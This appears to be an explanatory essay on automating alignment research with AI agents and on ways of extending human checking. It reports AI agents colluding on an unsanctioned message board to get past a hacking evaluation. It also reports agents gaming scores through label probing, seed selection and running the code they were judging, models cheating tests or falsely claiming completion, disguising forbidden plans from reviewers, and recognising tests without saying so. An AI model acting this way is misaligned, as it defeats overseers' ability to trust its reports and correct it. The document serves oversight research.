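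Agents may also work together to get past a test. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR (2026) investigated the incident. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned message board to find a way past a common hacking evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

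### Should AI do alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. If people can't keep up with AI, one option is to have AI do this research too. Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, argued for this in 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He proposed that people build a system just capable and trustworthy enough to help them develop better alignment techniques, rather than try to solve alignment once and for all. They would use those techniques to align a more capable system, and so on.

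In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike describes the goal as a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. Leike expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level researcher in their own field. If people could figure out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could too.

The plan assumes that evaluating research is easier than doing it. Christiano and Wentworth disagree about whether the same is true of work in general. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts that evaluation isn't easier for every task but claims that it is for academic research, including alignment research.

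In the discussion of the 2022 post, Leike separated two versions of this claim. The strong version, which Leike considered unlikely to be true, is that people can reliably avoid accepting bad proposals on their own. The weaker version is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Leike was fairly optimistic about this one, because AI can point out flaws that people would miss.

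One critic in the same discussion replied that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, citing the history of philosophy and cryptography. The critic guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning what makes such a system secure. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. The critic also asked how people would know when it was safe to stop looking for flaws and run the system, even if they did learn to distrust persuasive arguments and keep looking.

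A defender answered that recognizing a good encryption system is still easier than inventing one, and recognizing an attack is easier than finding it. But as in Christiano's exchange with Wentworth, recognition can be easier and still not be reliable enough when one mistake could be disastrous.

Another critic made a counting argument. If 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer but only 2^100 of them would work, a promising proposal picked at random would almost certainly fail, and choosing the ones that look even better wouldn't help. The defender objected that the same argument would apply to proposals written by people, which would mean that nearly all human alignment research is persuasive but wrong.

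The numbers are invented, and neither people nor AI systems pick proposals at random. The key factor is how a generator comes to prefer some proposals over others. Human researchers make honest mistakes, but nobody has trained them on millions of examples to win a reviewer's approval. One commenter therefore suggested training AI to imitate human alignment research, since that training wouldn't reward it for fooling reviewers.

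### Errors without sabotage

Much of this debate concerns AI that deceives its overseers, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that delegating research to AI could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Some research tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, have clear standards of success. Others are "fuzzy", meaning experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which people's judgment is systematically wrong.

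Much alignment research is hard to check because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to test something else, such as its honesty in a made-up situation, and judge how well the result predicts its behavior in a real one. AI agents doing this research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

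Even if every study is correct, people can combine them incorrectly. Suppose the chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals is 50% before any research, and ten studies each triple the odds that the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the final odds in favor of safety are 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one study, in which case the odds are about 3 to 1 and there is still a 25% chance that the model is dangerous. AIs doing research make this mistake more likely, because they can produce many studies quickly and copies of a model tend to share assumptions.

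Leike's optimism rests partly on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the conversation. Anthropic's models improved greatly on these audits during 2025. Leike also suggests that models could make up for their poor judgment about research by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting findings many times. People would then look only at those findings.

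Replication would remove lucky results, but copies of a model can make the same mistake every time. A reader of Leike's 2026 post adds that fuzzy decisions aren't confined to a few steps that people could check separately. Even an agent writing routine code decides what to plot and which patterns to report.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also argues that current alignment isn't good enough to let AI take over the research, because developers still haven't solved dishonesty and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure). Bowkis and colleagues cite supporting test results from earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

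Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* takes a middle position. It proposes starting with the research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, then using the results to help automate the rest. Anthropic has since tried the first step.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a small version of the problem that people would face in supervising a superhuman AI. A weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to make the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is

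gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between teacher and ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task where models predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents did better when each started with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon concentrated on the same few ideas.

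The ideas didn't always carry over to other settings.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Original chat task | 0.97 of the gap recovered |
| Best idea on mathematics and coding | Worked on both |
| A second idea on mathematics and coding | Worked on mathematics, failed on coding |
| One of the top ideas in Anthropic's own training system, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance |

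Wen and colleagues suspect that the last test failed because they didn't get good enough judgments from the larger model, so a better attempt might succeed. The 0.97 may also be somewhat too high, because the agents could submit unlimited answers and see the score each time.

The agents used these scores to cheat. They worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. They also trained with many random seeds (different random starting points) and kept the luckiest. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge from the weak model's labels. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

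Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with those ideas would have. This supports Leike's claim for current agents on a task with a score. Wen and colleagues expect later agents to produce ideas that are harder to check, and they think designing good tests is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research.

A follow-up study in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered a wider range of problems. It targeted ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. The agents saw their scores on several benchmarks but didn't know that the researchers had held back another.

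The leading method improved the hidden score for all ten behaviors, and the selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviors people had submitted ideas for. But the comparison favors the agents because only they could test and revise their methods. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck.

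The study also shows how a weak check can miss a harmful side effect. A method failed the check if it clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The winning methods all passed, yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test was too small to rule out chance for any single drop, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

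In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the same audit, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

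Both studies gave the agents a score to improve. They provide good evidence for Carlsmith's first step, but little about research for which nobody knows how to write a good test.

### Ways to extend human checking

Critiques are the simplest form of AI help. One AI system looks for flaws in another's work, and a person confirms them. In the example with 50 missed changes a day, a critic that caught 90% of what reviewers miss would bring the number back down to 5. A critic with nearly the same blind spots as the reviewers might catch only 10%, which would leave 45.

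Wen and colleagues tuned four methods by hand, including one that trained the strong model to write critiques that helped the weak one judge. None recovered more than 23% of the gap on the chat task. The weak model had only half a billion parameters, so it may have been much worse at using critiques than a person would be.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the weakest point in the other's argument. If a proof with 1,000 steps is wrong, the opponent only has to point to one false step, and the judge only has to check that one. But a debate can fail if the judge can't tell whether the disputed step is correct.

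Bowkis and colleagues also think existing forms of debate are poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe overall. That judgment combines many uncertain results and can be badly wrong even if every individual statement is true. In the example with ten studies, an opponent could point out that they share an assumption, but the judge would still have to decide how much that matters.

Another approach is to break a task into parts that people can judge more easily, often with AI help on each part. This works well if the parts are simple and it is clear how to combine the answers. But if a conclusion depends on 20 parts, and people judge each one correctly 95% of the time, they get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. Some parts may also be nearly as hard as the original question. For example, someone still has to decide how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger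 one.

Leike says Anthropic's research on overseeing more capable AI focused on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 but didn't make much progress. The team's best guess for why is that the fuzzy tasks with known answers, which researchers need to measure success, don't benefit much from reasoning.

Developers can also make AI systems produce work that is easier to check. In the August study, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, and it couldn't change the paper afterwards. One AI monitor searched the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejected the method if the paper didn't match the code. People could then read the paper instead of the code.

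A later check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer, for instance by disguising a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task, and none became a reported method. But the true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and monitored it, so the monitor may have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

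Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work understandable, so that they don't pursue high scores with methods nobody can follow. This could help people a great deal, but it needs an independent check on whether the agents' explanations are true. If the reward depends only on whether people find an explanation clear, agents may learn to write clear explanations of things they didn't do.

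Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. This sometimes reveals a bad plan, but models don't write down everything that affects their behavior. Lermen cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview mentioned possibly being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while measurements of its internal activity suggested that it recognized a test in 29%.

Researchers could compare these methods on problems that experts can judge but other people can't. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts different kinds of AI help and measuring how much each kind improves their judgments. They also suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a set of research papers while another uses AI to find those errors. Companies would then know which errors their reviewers tend to miss before relying on those reviewers to judge a powerful model.

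### Does the bottleneck protect people?

Slow checking could make AI safer. As long as a company waits for people to approve important changes, its AI can't move much faster than those reviewers can follow. The reviewers also stay familiar with the work and have more time to notice problems. Lermen thinks AI might go from human-level to far beyond it very quickly, which could make this extra time valuable.

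But a shortage of checking doesn't slow all research equally. Lermen argues that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research because it has clearer scores. If people have to judge alignment research while computers can score most capabilities research, the bottleneck mainly slows safety work. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days.

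The bottleneck also gives companies a reason to skip checks. As Genewein and colleagues point out, when AI can do most tasks cheaply, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else, which increases the pressure to automate them. The economist Christian Catalini, with Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, makes a related argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. As Murray summarizes it in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, and competition pushes companies to use work nobody has fully checked.

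Catalini compares unchecked work to a debt that eventually comes due. Companies may be tempted to have AI check AI, which can create false confidence if both systems share the same assumptions. The economy could then produce much more without a matching gain in quality.

A company might skip review even when review is worthwhile for society. Suppose it costs $50 to review each of the 100,000 daily changes, or $5 million a day. Review catches 95 harmful changes a day, at about $53,000 each. If a harmful change does $200,000 of damage, review is worth the money. But if the company pays for only $20,000 of that damage and its customers bear the rest, the company saves money by skipping review.

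Making companies pay for more of the damage would change this. Catalini expects the most successful companies to be those that understand the risks of their AI's work well enough to take responsibility for it, which the paper calls "liability as a service." This approach works better for ordinary software failures than for catastrophes, because no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

The evidence from software supports Catalini's concern, since reviewers who faced more changes approved more of them without comment. A checking bottleneck protects people only if a company can't easily get around it. For example, a rule requiring an outside evaluation before anyone deploys a model is harder to get around than a reviewer's approval, though an evaluator with too little time could still approve a dangerous model.

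The supply of capable reviewers could also shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing simpler versions of it, and AI is taking over many of those entry-level tasks. Murray, drawing on research cited in Catalini's paper, reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. Companies that want experienced people to check AI's work in ten years may have to keep training beginners, even when AI can do the beginners' tasks for less.
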